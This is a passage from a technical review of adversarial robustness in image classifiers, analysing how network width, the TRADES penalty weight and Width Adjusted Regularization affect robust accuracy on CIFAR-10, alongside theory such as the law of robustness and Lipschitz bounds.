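| 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | **56.43%** |
| 21 | 46.26% | 55.31% | 56.07% |

The best value of λ, the strength of the robustness penalty, rises from 9 to 12 to 18 as the network widens. At λ = 6, a width factor of 10 looks slightly worse than a factor of 5, but at λ = 18 it is a full point better. Raising λ from 6 to 18 adds 2.25 points to the widest network's robust accuracy.

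The apparent loss at λ = 6 is weak evidence that widening can hurt, because it is only 0.27 points and the widest network's result has an uncertainty of 0.39. The order also changed when Wu and colleagues used other attacks. At λ = 6, the factor-10 network beat the factor-5 network by 0.55 points under FAB, 0.85 under Square Attack and 0.88 under C&W, an older attack by Carlini and Wagner. FAB gave the lowest accuracy for both networks, so it sets the tightest limit on their true robustness.

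The evidence that the best λ rises with width is stronger. Under each of those three attacks, with λ values of 6, 12 and 18, the narrowest network did best at 6, the middle one at 12 and the widest at 18. The benefit of retuning varies by attack, though. Raising λ from 6 to 18 on the widest network added 2.06 points under PGD in this set of tests, 1.38 under FAB, 0.55 under C&W and 0.40 under Square Attack.

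PGD can also make wide networks look more robust than they are. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), a CIFAR-10 network scored 10.14 points higher under an ℓ2 PGD attack than one a sixteenth as wide. After corrections for zero losses and for inputs where the loss has no gradient, the gap fell to 0.41 points. This was an extreme case, and the corrections made less difference under other attacks.

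The peaks in the table are also quite flat. Using λ = 12 for all three networks would put the narrowest one 0.14 points and the widest one 0.45 points below their best results. Raising λ moderately above 6 recovers most of what wide networks lose at that setting, so a designer doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

### Stability in error

Wu and colleagues found that perturbation stability fell as width increased, and concluded that wider networks are "more vulnerable to adversarial perturbation". At λ = 6, stability fell from 69.33% at a widening factor of 1 to 67.25% at a factor of 10, while natural accuracy rose from 76.26% to 84.90%.

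These figures are enough to divide the test set into four groups. The narrow network was stable on 69.33% of images and robust on 47.81%, so on the remaining 21.52% it was stable but wrong. It was correct on 76.26%, so on 28.45% it was correct but unstable. That leaves 2.22% on which it was neither. The same subtractions for the wide network give the second column:

| Group of test images, λ = 6 | Widening factor 1 | Widening factor 10 |
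|---|---|---|
| Robust: correct and stable | 47.81% | 54.18% |
| Stable but wrong | 21.52% | 13.07% |
| Correct but unstable | 28.45% | 30.72% |
| Neither | 2.22% | 2.03% |

The narrow network misclassifies nearly a third of its stable images, and an attacker doesn't need to change those predictions. The wide network has 8.45 points fewer stable but misclassified images and 6.37 points more robust images, which together account for the entire 2.08-point fall in stability.

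Errors are far more stable than correct answers in these results. The narrow network kept its label on 91% of the images it misclassified but only 63% of those it classified correctly. Part of this difference probably comes from the attack. Standard PGD raises the loss on the correct label, so if the network already gives a wrong label, PGD pushes it further from the correct one but does little to move it to a different wrong one. An attack designed to change any prediction would probably find more unstable errors, and it would lower the measured stability of the narrow network more than that of wider ones, since the narrow network makes more errors.

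A network that becomes more accurate will therefore lose stability even if it is no easier to fool. If the wide network had kept its labels as often as the narrow network did, for 63% of correct predictions and 91% of errors, its higher natural accuracy would have given it a stability of 66.9%, slightly below the 67.25% it actually had. The wide network's greater accuracy accounts for the entire fall in stability at λ = 6.

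So the wide network is more vulnerable only in the sense that an attacker can change a slightly larger share of its predictions. Under attack, it misclassifies 45.8% of images, while the narrow network misclassifies 52.2%. Even among the images that each network classifies correctly before the attack, the wide network remains correct under attack slightly more often (63.8% against 62.7%), and this is true at all six values of λ.

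The comparison between factors of 5 and 10 is less favourable to width. At every λ, the factor-5 network resisted the attack on a larger share of its correct images than the factor-10 network did, including 64.5% at λ = 6. The wider network's extra correct images may be hard ones that lie close to a decision boundary. Testing both networks only on the images that both classify correctly would show whether that is the reason.

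### Why the best penalty weight rises

The "neither" group is small in all 18 TRADES settings, between 1.7% and 2.4% of the test set. This gives a simple rule for them, accurate to within 0.4 points:

robust accuracy ≈ natural accuracy + perturbation stability − 98

A larger λ increases stability but lowers natural accuracy. Robust accuracy rises as long as the gain in stability exceeds the loss in natural accuracy, and it peaks when the gain and the loss are equal. For the narrowest network, raising λ from 9 to 12 lowered natural accuracy by 1.49 points and raised stability by 1.41, so robust accuracy had already peaked.

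The exchange rate is better for wide networks. Raising λ from 6 to 18 had these effects, in percentage points:

| Widening factor | Natural accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.13 | +5.30 | −0.79 | +6.09 |
| 5 | −4.47 | +5.50 | +0.98 | +4.52 |
| 10 | −2.69 | +4.79 | +2.25 | +2.54 |

All three networks gained about five points of stability. The narrow network's gain came entirely from images it misclassified, while almost half of the wide network's gain came from images it classified correctly. This is plausibly because a narrow network lacks the capacity to satisfy a heavy penalty without giving up some distinctions between classes, whereas a wide one can keep them while smoothing its predictions. If so, a wide network needs a larger λ mainly because it can tolerate one, and the need for a larger λ doesn't indicate that width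 is harmful.

### Standard adversarial training and other networks

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the general loss described earlier, in which λ = 1 gives standard adversarial training. They set the penalty to zero whenever it would have been negative. A negative penalty can occur early in training, when a short attack sometimes fails and leaves the loss lower than it was on the original image.

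| λ | Widening factor 1 | Widening factor 5 | Widening factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 47.99% | 50.87% | 50.12% |
| 1.25 | **49.24%** | 53.10% | 51.97% |
| 1.50 | 49.11% | 54.15% | 53.25% |
| 1.75 | 48.32% | **54.36%** | 53.65% |
| 2.00 | 47.44% | 54.10% | **55.78%** |

The best λ again rises with width, and for the widest network it is the largest value tried, so the true optimum may be higher. The loss in natural accuracy varies even more with width than it does with TRADES. When λ rose from 1 to 2, the narrowest network lost 7.63 points of natural accuracy and the widest lost 0.21.

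The 55.78% in the last row should be treated with some caution, because it is the only entry in which the widest network beats the middle one. It is 2.13 points above the figure for λ = 1.75, yet natural accuracy fell by 0.11 points and stability rose by only 0.04. If all three numbers are right, the "neither" group grew from 2.5% to 4.7% of the test set. No other step between neighbouring values of λ, in either table, changes that group by more than 0.8 points. The jump may be real, but an error in one number would also explain it. Without that entry, the widest network's accuracy still rises with λ up to 1.75, but it stays below the middle network's.

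Standard adversarial training also provides the best evidence for the claim that wider networks are more vulnerable. At λ = 1, the networks resisted the attack on 62.1%, 59.3% and 58.5% of the images they classified correctly, in order of increasing width. Stability fell by 4.86 points from the narrowest to the widest network, and greater accuracy explains only about 1.6 points of that drop. The rest may come from harder images that only the wide network classifies correctly, or from predictions that really are easier to change. Even so, the widest network was robust on more images than the narrowest.

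On CIFAR-100, the best TRADES λ under PGD was again 6 for the narrowest network, 12 for the middle one and 18 for the widest. The widest network improved from 30.48% to 32.98%, and it might have improved further with a larger λ, since only 6, 12 and 18 were tried. At λ = 6 it trailed the middle network by 0.25 points under PGD but led under FAB, Square Attack and C&W, as on CIFAR-10.

The effect was much weaker in DenseNet-BC-40, a 40-layer network in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. Its growth rate, the number of channels each layer adds, serves as its width. Wu and colleagues found that λ = 6 worked best at a growth rate of 12 and λ = 12 at a growth rate of 64, but the wide version gained only 0.34 points from the larger value. Under the C&W attack, the narrow version also did best at λ = 12, by less than a tenth of a point. These results agree with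 the WideResNet results but add little to them.

Wu and colleagues also trained two 50-layer WideResNets on ImageNet with fast single-step training, both at λ = 1. Doubling the width lowered stability from 72.29% to 70.10% but raised robust accuracy from 38.34% to 51.65%. The result confirms, as they say, that width reduces stability, but it also shows that the reduction can matter little. Because they tested only one value of λ, the experiment does not show whether the wider network needed a larger λ.

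### The local Lipschitz constant and Lemma 4.2

To explain why stability falls with width, Wu and colleagues turned to the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss can change near an input. It is the largest size that the loss gradient reaches anywhere within the budget. If an attacker can move an input by at most ε, then

rise in loss under attack ≤ ε × local Lipschitz constant

For an ℓ∞ budget, the size of the gradient is the sum of its absolute values, because the attacker can move every pixel value at once. For an ℓ2 budget, it is the gradient's ordinary length.

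Their Lemma 4.2 concerns a fully connected network with H layers of m units each and an ℓ2 budget. With high probability over the random initial weights, the length of the loss gradient at every point within the budget is at most a constant times √(mH). Quadrupling the width therefore doubles the limit. The lemma assumes that:

- the first and last layers keep their initial weights throughout training;
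- training moves the weights of each other layer by a total distance of at most R/√m, for some fixed R;
- the width m is at least the number of input values, and also large enough relative to the depth;
- the loss cannot change arbitrarily fast with the network's output;
- R/√m + ε is at most c / (H⁶(log m)³), where c is a small constant.

In the proof, the gradient is a product of the layers' weight matrices, with zeros wherever a unit is inactive. At the original input before training, this product has size at most of order √(mH). Training and perturbing the input can add a term of order (R/√m + ε)^(1/3) × H² × √(m log m), which the last assumption keeps too small to affect the result. The growth with width therefore comes from the bound on the untrained network.

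These conditions are far from those of the experiments. For a fully connected network with 34 layers of 3,072 units, the last one requires a budget of less than about a trillionth of c, whereas the usual budget of 8/255 per colour value allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74 to a CIFAR-10 image. WideResNets are also convolutional, and adversarial training moves their weights a long way. The setting comes from *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019), which uses it to prove that adversarial training can reach a low loss under attack. That paper favoured larger networks, because it also proved that fitting data robustly takes more capacity than fitting it ordinarily. Training that barely moves the weights may not produce much robustness, because *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that networks trained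 in this way remain vulnerable to single-step attacks.

Even where the assumptions hold, the lemma gives only an upper limit on how fast the loss can rise. That limit is higher for wider networks, but this does not prove that they are easier to attack. Proving that would also require a lower limit that grows with width.

In an untrained network with one hidden layer, the gap between the lemma's limit and the actual gradient grows with width. Gao and colleagues initialize the hidden weights with variance 2/m and the output weights with variance 1, where m is the number of hidden units. The gradient for one input value is a sum over the active hidden units, about half of the m units, and each adds a product of two weights that has variance 2/m. The sum therefore has a variance of about 1 at any width. With 3,072 input values, the whole gradient has a length of about √3072, or 55, whether the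 layer has 3,072 units or 307,200. The lemma's limit grows tenfold between those two widths.

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also derives an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant that grows with width, which doesn't show that the constant itself grows. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) points out that an earlier theorem favouring large networks gives only a lower limit on the constant. That limit shrinks as networks grow, but this doesn't prove that large networks are robust.

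Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how loose such limits can be after ordinary training. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the simplest upper limit was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest gradient they found on real images. In a two-dimensional example small enough to check densely, the largest gradient was 136 on the training points and 144 over a million sampled points, while the upper limit was 389. The true value was close to what they measured on the data. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports that measured limits rise and then fall as networks grow, peaking near the size at which a network can just fit its training data, so they do not always grow steadily with width.

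*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) replies directly to the lemma. It proves an upper limit that is almost independent of width for very wide networks, whereas the limit of Wu and colleagues grows as √m. The two limits apply to slightly different quantities. Zhu and colleagues use "perturbation stability" for the average change in output under random perturbations, so a higher value means a less robust network. An attacker, however, chooses the worst perturbation. The paper's experiments also used ordinary training. Its proof shows that the √m growth is not inevitable, but it doesn't test the CIFAR-10 results.

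The better evidence for the Lipschitz explanation is a direct measurement by Wu and colleagues. They recorded the largest loss gradient among the ten steps of each training attack, and it was generally larger in wider networks. But a larger gradient doesn't always mean a less stable prediction. Doubling a network's raw outputs doubles the rate at which they change, but it also doubles the top class's lead over the others, so no decision changes. A wide network's larger gradients may simply reflect greater confidence from fitting the data better. Comparing each network's gradients with the size of its lead would be a fairer test.

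### Width Adjusted Regularization

Searching for the best λ on a wide network is expensive. One training run of WRN-34-10 took Wu and colleagues 32 hours on a single GPU, so trying six values took 192. Their cheaper method, Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), assumes that the best balance between the two parts of the loss is roughly the same at every width, even though the best λ is not. It works as follows:

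1. Tune λ by hand on a very narrow network. They used a widening factor of 0.5 and found a best λ of 6.
2. When that network has finished training, record the ratio of its natural loss to its penalty term, before multiplying by λ. This target ratio, ζ, was 30.
3. Start training the wide network with λ = 0.
4. For each batch, attack the images, compute both parts of the loss and update λ by the rule below.
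5. Update the weights using the new λ, and repeat the last two steps until training ends.

new λ = max( old λ + 0.1 × (ζ − natural loss / penalty term), 0 )

If the natural loss is 20 times the penalty term, the ratio is 10 below its target of 30, and λ rises by 0.1 × 10 = 1. The heavier penalty pushes the network towards more stable predictions, which shrinks the penalty term and raises the ratio. If the ratio overshoots to 35, λ falls by 0.5. Wu and colleagues report that the factor of 0.1 needs no careful tuning.

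| Network | Method | Final λ | Robust accuracy (PGD) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | λ from the narrow network | 6.00 | 47.81% | 30 |
| | Six trials | 9.00 | 48.01% | 72 |
| | WAR | 9.12 | 48.06% | 30 |
| WRN-34-5 | λ from the narrow network | 6.00 | 54.45% | 38 |
| | Six trials | 12.00 | 55.61% | 120 |
| | WAR | 14.37 | 55.62% | 38 |
| WRN-34-10 | λ from the narrow network | 6.00 | 54.18% | 50 |
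| | Six trials | 18.00 | 56.43% | 192 |
| | WAR | 16.43 | 56.46% | 50 |

The hours for WAR include 18 for tuning the narrow network. WAR matched the full search at every width and took about a quarter of the time on the widest network. Its final values of λ also rise with width, which independently supports the pattern in the main experiment. The saving is smaller if a designer will accept a good guess at λ. A single WRN-34-10 run at λ = 12 took 32 hours and reached 55.98%, about half a point less than WAR.

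Under AutoAttack, the WRN-34-10 trained with WAR reached 54.73% accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network of the same size. It also beat two networks twice as wide, one trained with early stopping (53.42%) and one with hypersphere embedding (53.74%). The baselines came from a public leaderboard and had different training schedules, so some of WAR's 1.65-point lead over TRADES may come from its schedule.

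The AutoAttack figure is also hard to reconcile with the earlier tests. FAB is one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so accuracy under AutoAttack should not be higher than under FAB alone. Yet the WRN-34-10 trained at a fixed λ of 18, with nearly the same accuracy under PGD, had only 54.06% under FAB. The AutoAttack figure is higher than this by almost half of WAR's lead, so the two networks, or the settings of FAB, must have differed in some further way.

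With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, WAR raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 59.53% to 60.02%, a much smaller gain. Doubling the widening factor to 20, with λ adjusted, raised it to 61.84%, so the extra width added more than adjusting λ had.

The best λ also depends on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with adversarial weight perturbation, which already steers training toward flatter solutions. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 59.01% at the default λ of 6, 59.34% at 12 and 58.72% at 18. Raising λ from 6 to 12 gained only a third of a point and lowered natural accuracy by 3.6 points. A λ of 18, the best value for plain TRADES on the same network, was worse than the default.

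## What theory says about width

Wu and colleagues' Lemma 4.2 gives an upper limit on how fast a network's loss can change, and that limit rises with width. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a lower limit that falls as a network gains parameters, and concludes that robustness requires large networks. Both results can be true because the lemma describes networks close to their random starting weights, while Bubeck and Sellke's theorem describes the smoothest fit that any network of a given size could achieve.

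### The law of robustness

A model with n adjustable parameters can usually fit n labels, just as n unknowns are usually enough to satisfy n equations. Bubeck and Sellke asked how many parameters it takes to fit the labels smoothly. Their law of robustness applies to a model with p parameters and n training inputs, each consisting of d numbers. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, then

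Lipschitz constant ≥ about √(nd/p)

The Lipschitz constant here is that of the model's output over all inputs, with distance measured in the ℓ2 norm. The full formula also has logarithmic factors and a factor that grows as the training error drops further below the noise level. By this formula, a model whose Lipschitz constant stays around 1 needs about nd parameters, d times as many as a model that only fits the labels.

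The law holds for any training method. It covers deep networks, including convolutional ones, where a shared weight counts once. It assumes that:

- a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the output, and the parameters stay within a generous limit on their size (otherwise a single huge number could encode a whole catalogue of functions);
- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them;
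- the labels contain some noise, so no function of the input predicts them perfectly.

Isoperimetry holds for high-dimensional Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. Bubeck and Sellke expect real images to behave similarly but do not prove it.

The argument is short if the labels are random, either +1 or −1, and constants don't matter:

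1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data. By isoperimetry its output is nearly constant, so it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. For at least one of the two labels, the chance that it gives that label on a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. Roughly half of the n inputs have that label, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
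3. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions.
4. The chance that any of them fits the data is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

The limit is nearly the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a smooth fit with n(d + 1) parameters by placing a bump at each training input, with a height equal to the input's label. This model outputs zero away from the training inputs, so a model can be smooth and fit every training label but still be useless on new images.

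The law still applies to a large network that is made smaller after training. If most of its weights are zero, only the nonzero ones count towards p, apart from a logarithmic factor. For the same reason, the law also applies to distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one.

For a network with D layers, the general formula becomes √(nd/(Dp)). Bubeck and Sellke caution against reading this as favouring depth over width, because the dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate.

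### Doubling the width of a WideResNet

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is 153.6 million. Counting the weights of three 34-layer WideResNets gives these limits:

| Network | Weights | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-5 | 11.5 million | 3.6 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.1 million | 1.8 |
| WRN-34-20 | 184.5 million | 0.9 |

Doubling the widening factor roughly quadruples the number of parameters, p, which halves the limit. In a network with one hidden layer, the number of inputs stays fixed, so doubling the width only doubles p and divides the limit by about 1.4.

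The ratios in the table mean more than the values, because the law leaves out constants and the result depends on how the inputs are scaled. The result also depends on which dimension is used for d. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel grids, so their effective dimension may be far below 3,072. If it were 100, nd would be 5 million and all three networks would already have enough parameters, so the law would give no reason to widen them.

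A wide network can represent any function a narrow one can by setting its extra weights to zero, so its smoothest possible fit is at least as smooth. But gradient descent may not find that fit. Suppose the smoothest fits at widening factors of 5 and 10 have Lipschitz constants of 3.6 and 1.8. Training could still produce networks with constants of 20 and 28 without violating the law. Those constants would grow with the square root of width, as the limit in Lemma 4.2 does.

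### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so one parameter per label would be 60,000 parameters. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires about 1 to 10 million.

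The law comes closer, although the jump happened at about a fifth of its lowest estimate. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The law concerns training error and ℓ2 distances, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks. The law also omits constants, so agreement to within a factor of ten is weak evidence for it.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for ImageNet's 14 million images would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, which implies an effective dimension of about 700 to 7,000. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. They also cite a published estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, within the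 range already in use. They note that tightly clustered data can behave as if its dimension were higher, so the right number remains uncertain.

The requirement may also be much smaller if images don't satisfy isoperimetry. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a number of parameters proportional to n, not nd, may be enough for a smooth fit to general data.

### Lazy and feature-learning networks

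Theorists have to follow the weights as they change to predict what training produces, which is much easier if the weights barely move. A very wide network can fit its data while each weight moves only slightly, because many small changes add up. Its hidden units then keep detecting roughly the same random patterns as before training, and the network learns mainly by combining those patterns differently. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far from their starting values and the hidden units learn to detect patterns in the data. Which regime a network is in depends on both its width and the size of its starting weights.

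Zhu and colleagues studied both regimes in fully connected ReLU networks. They put an upper limit on average sensitivity, the average change in output under small random perturbations, divided by the perturbation budget. For a lazy network with L layers, m units per layer and o outputs, with the starting weights usual in this branch of theory,

average sensitivity ≤ about √(L³m/o) × exp(−m/L³) + 1

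The square root grows with width and the exponential shrinks, so the limit first rises and then falls. With ten layers and ten outputs, the limit is 40 at a width of 16, 137 at 500, 5.8 at 5,000 and 1.05 at 10,000. It peaks at a width of L³/2, where L is the number of layers, so deeper networks have to be much wider before extra width lowers the limit.

The effect of depth depends on how the weights are initialized. With He initialization (variance 2/m), the limit has the same shape as above, and depth tends to raise it. With LeCun initialization (variance 1/m), each layer beyond the second multiplies the limit by 0.71, for a total factor of 1/16 in a ten-layer network.

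That reduction doesn't necessarily make the network's decisions more stable, because the whole output shrinks, including the top class's lead. A ReLU layer removes about half of the signal's energy, and the smaller weights of LeCun initialization don't make up for the loss. Zhu and colleagues add that deep networks with these starting weights are hard to train.

Experiments on MNIST tested the formula with ordinary training, widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10 layers. At all five depths tested, average sensitivity rose and then fell as the networks widened. In lazy two-layer networks, the weights of wider networks also moved less relative to their starting size, as the theory assumes.

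For feature learning, Zhu and colleagues proved a limit on sensitivity only for two-layer networks with very small starting weights. This limit falls steadily as width increases. If the starting weights have a typical size of 1/m², where m is the width, doubling the width divides the limit by at least 2.8. In their MNIST tests, sensitivity in the feature-learning regime also fell steadily with width and was lower than in the lazy regime.

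The proof applies only to widths far above n² (for MNIST, far more than 3.6 billion hidden units) and only to the early part of training. At a width of 1,000, the starting weights would be about a millionth in size, so the output would start very close to zero. The low sensitivity may be partly because the network has not learned much yet.

### Why long training could undo robustness

In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) used the lazy regime to explain why networks lose robustness late in adversarial training. They studied fully connected networks as the width of every layer approaches infinity. Their main tool was the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network this kernel stays fixed throughout training, so with a squared loss they could write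 down the network's output at any time t.

In ordinary training, the errors on the training images shrink as exp(−Θt), where Θ is the kernel. In adversarial training, they shrink as exp(−ΘΞ(t)). In the infinite-width limit, Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix, and each of its entries corresponds to one training image. An image's entries grow faster if the attack on it is stronger or if the network's output is more sensitive to changes in it. The attack therefore makes the network fit some images sooner than others.

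Take two training images, A and B, that do not affect each other, each with a kernel value of 1. Suppose adversarial training speeds up the fitting of A by a factor of 2 and of B by a factor of 4. The share of each label that the network has fitted is then:

| Training time | Ordinary training, A and B | Adversarial training, A | Adversarial training, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 39% | 63% |
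| 1 | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Early in training, B influences the adversarially trained network's predictions for new images more than A does. By time 5, both networks have fitted both images almost completely, so their predictions for new images are almost the same too. Fu and Wang call this "AT degeneration". With unlimited training time, adversarial training ends at the same predictions as ordinary training from the same starting weights and loses the robustness it had added. On this account, early stopping works because it preserves the unequal influence of the training images.

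The theory simplifies the attack to one that follows the gradient for a fixed time at an adjustable rate, rather than stopping at the edge of a perturbation budget. The formula also uses the untrained network's gradient for this attack, and the argument for degeneration assumes small perturbations.

To test the theory, Fu and Wang designed Adv-NTK, a method that tunes the entries of Ξ directly. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to build an infinitely wide network and 2,000 more to tune it. The finite networks trained on all 12,000. Robust accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255 was:

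| Network | Finite width, adversarial training | Infinite width, no adversarial training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
| 5 fully connected layers | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
| 10 fully connected layers | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |

The ten-layer finite network scored exactly 10% in all three runs, which is no better than guessing. It evidently failed to train, so beating it means little. The other rows show that unequal weighting can make an infinitely wide network fairly robust for one trained on so little data.

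The Adv-NTK results are weaker evidence about robust overfitting. Adv-NTK chooses the weighting by attacking held-out images, so its success doesn't show that finite networks lose robustness because such a weighting fades. It also didn't beat the best checkpoints of the finite networks. Fu and Wang attribute this to nonlinear behaviour that their theory leaves out. Comparing the predictions of a long-trained robust network with those of an ordinary one would test the theory's explanation of robust overfitting more directly.

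### From a smooth fit to robustness on new images

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on test data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the two by comparing the loss under attack on training and test data. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, R the squared loss on unperturbed training inputs, L the model's Lipschitz constant and ρ the ℓ2 budget. Then

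robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

An attack can change the output by at most Lρ, so a smooth model that fits the training labels also has a low training loss under attack. Its expected loss on new data can't fall below the noise variance σ², with or without an attack. If σ² = 0.25, the training loss without an attack is R = 0.04, and Lρ = 0.1, then the training loss under attack is at most (√0.04 + 0.1)² = 0.09. The gap between the expected and training losses under attack is therefore at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The guaranteed gap is larger for smoother models only because their training loss under attack is lower.

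More and colleagues then derived a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant that grows as n^(1/d), the same rate as in earlier work on arbitrary data. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3072), or about 1.004, so the limit barely changes with the amount of data. The limit also doesn't contain p, so it can't be used to predict the effect of width. When they considered only models with small losses, the limit also depended on the attack budget.

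Width appears in many upper bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can match random labels. A set with high complexity has more room to overfit. Adversarial attacks can raise this complexity, and earlier bounds on the increase for deep networks grew with width and depth. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives a bound that includes neither width nor depth and depends instead on how quickly the loss can rise with distance from the training inputs. Width may still affect this bound indirectly if wider networks have steeper losses.

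Chu also reports a classification experiment on real-world data in which the increase in complexity did not blow up with width, depth or the dimension of the data. This is evidence against the older, pessimistic limits, but it does not measure accuracy under attack. Chu's related limit on test loss is of little use for images because its error term shrinks as N^(−1/n), where N is the number of examples and n the number of input values. For data the size of MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, N^(−1/n) is 0.986, compared with 0.004 for the usual 1/√N.

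### Tests on networks of practical size

Rice and colleagues' widest network, a WRN-28-20, has about 146 million weights, close to the 153.6 million that the law of robustness requires for CIFAR-10 if every pixel value counts as a dimension. Consistent with the law, this network ended training more robust than the network half as wide, but it still showed robust overfitting.

Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could avoid the need for a large model, because the law applies only once a model fits the noise. They cite Rice and colleagues' results as confirmation. But those results don't show that fitting noise caused the decline, since robust overfitting can also occur in linear classifiers trained on noise-free data.

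Fu and Wang's prediction matches the direction of the change better than its size. Complete degeneration would leave a network about as easy to fool as one without adversarial training. Their infinitely wide networks without adversarial training had robust accuracies between 1% and 10% at a budget of 8/255, while Rice and colleagues' WRN-28-10 still had a robust accuracy of 48.6% after 200 epochs. The theory allows unlimited training time, so longer training might lower that accuracy further, but the theory doesn't predict how fast a network of finite width should decline.

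Zhu and colleagues' turning point is harder to check. Their formula gives a width of about 20,000 for a 34-layer network, but the widest layers of WRN-34-10 have 640 channels. Wu and colleagues found that loss gradients generally grew with width up to that of WRN-34-10, which is consistent with these networks being well below the turning point. The comparison is rough because the formula omits constants and describes fully connected networks without adversarial training.

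## Where to put width: stages and the balance with depth

Wu and colleagues widened the whole network by a single factor. A WideResNet has three stages, though, and a designer can give each one its own widening factor and its own number of blocks. The stages differ in what a channel costs, as a count for WRN-34-10 shows:

| Stage | Feature map | Blocks | Channels | Weights | Multiplications per image |
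|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 5 | 160 | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion |
| 2 | 16×16 | 5 | 320 | 8.8 million | 2.3 billion |
| 3 | 8×8 | 5 | 640 | 35.2 million | 2.3 billion |

The last stage holds three quarters of the weights but does only a third of the computation, because each of its weights acts at 64 positions instead of 1,024. Narrowing it makes the network much smaller but not much faster. Two networks with the same number of weights can therefore need very different amounts of computation, which affects several of the comparisons below.

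### Cutting one stage at a time

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hanxun Huang and colleagues varied the stages of WRN-34-10 separately. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 10-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, and tested it with 20-step PGD.

For depth, they tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks in every stage, which makes 125 networks. The standard design came 45th. These are the five best, with the standard design in the last row:

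| Blocks per stage | Weights | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 22.2 million | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 9-9-1 | 25.9 million | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7-9-3 | 39.7 million | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7-7-1 | 21.3 million | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| 7-5-1 | 17.6 million | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 | 46.2 million | 87.06% | 51.43% |

All five have only one or three blocks in the last stage. The number of weights was a poor predictor of robustness. Some networks with 20 million weights were more robust than others with more than 80 million, and robust accuracy varied by about six points among those with about 20 million.

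For width, they changed one stage at a time and left the other two at a factor of 10. Narrowing the first or second stage to a factor of 4 lowered robust accuracy, and going on to 2 made little further difference. Narrowing the last stage raised it:

| Widening factors | Weights | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 | 46.2 million | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 10-10-8 | 33.8 million | 87.17% | 52.62% |
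| 10-10-6 | 24.1 million | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.1 million | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 10-10-2 | 12.7 million | 86.79% | 53.95% |

The standard network's robust accuracy is 51.43% in one table and 52.04% in the other, so differences of about half a point may be due to chance. The order of the five best depth settings therefore means little. The rise from 52.04% to 54.28% is more convincing because it is larger and robust accuracy increased at every step. Natural accuracy barely changed, so the gain came from more stable predictions.

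The last stage can also become too small. Removing it left robust accuracy about two points below the standard network's. With one block and a widening factor of 2 there, the network only matched the standard one, though it had less than a third of the weights. Hanxun Huang and colleagues then tested all 25 combinations of their five depth and five width settings, and none beat the plain 10-10-4 design.

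### WRN-34-R

They next scaled the 10-10-4 design up and down, keeping its proportions and its 34 layers:

| Widening factors | Weights | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
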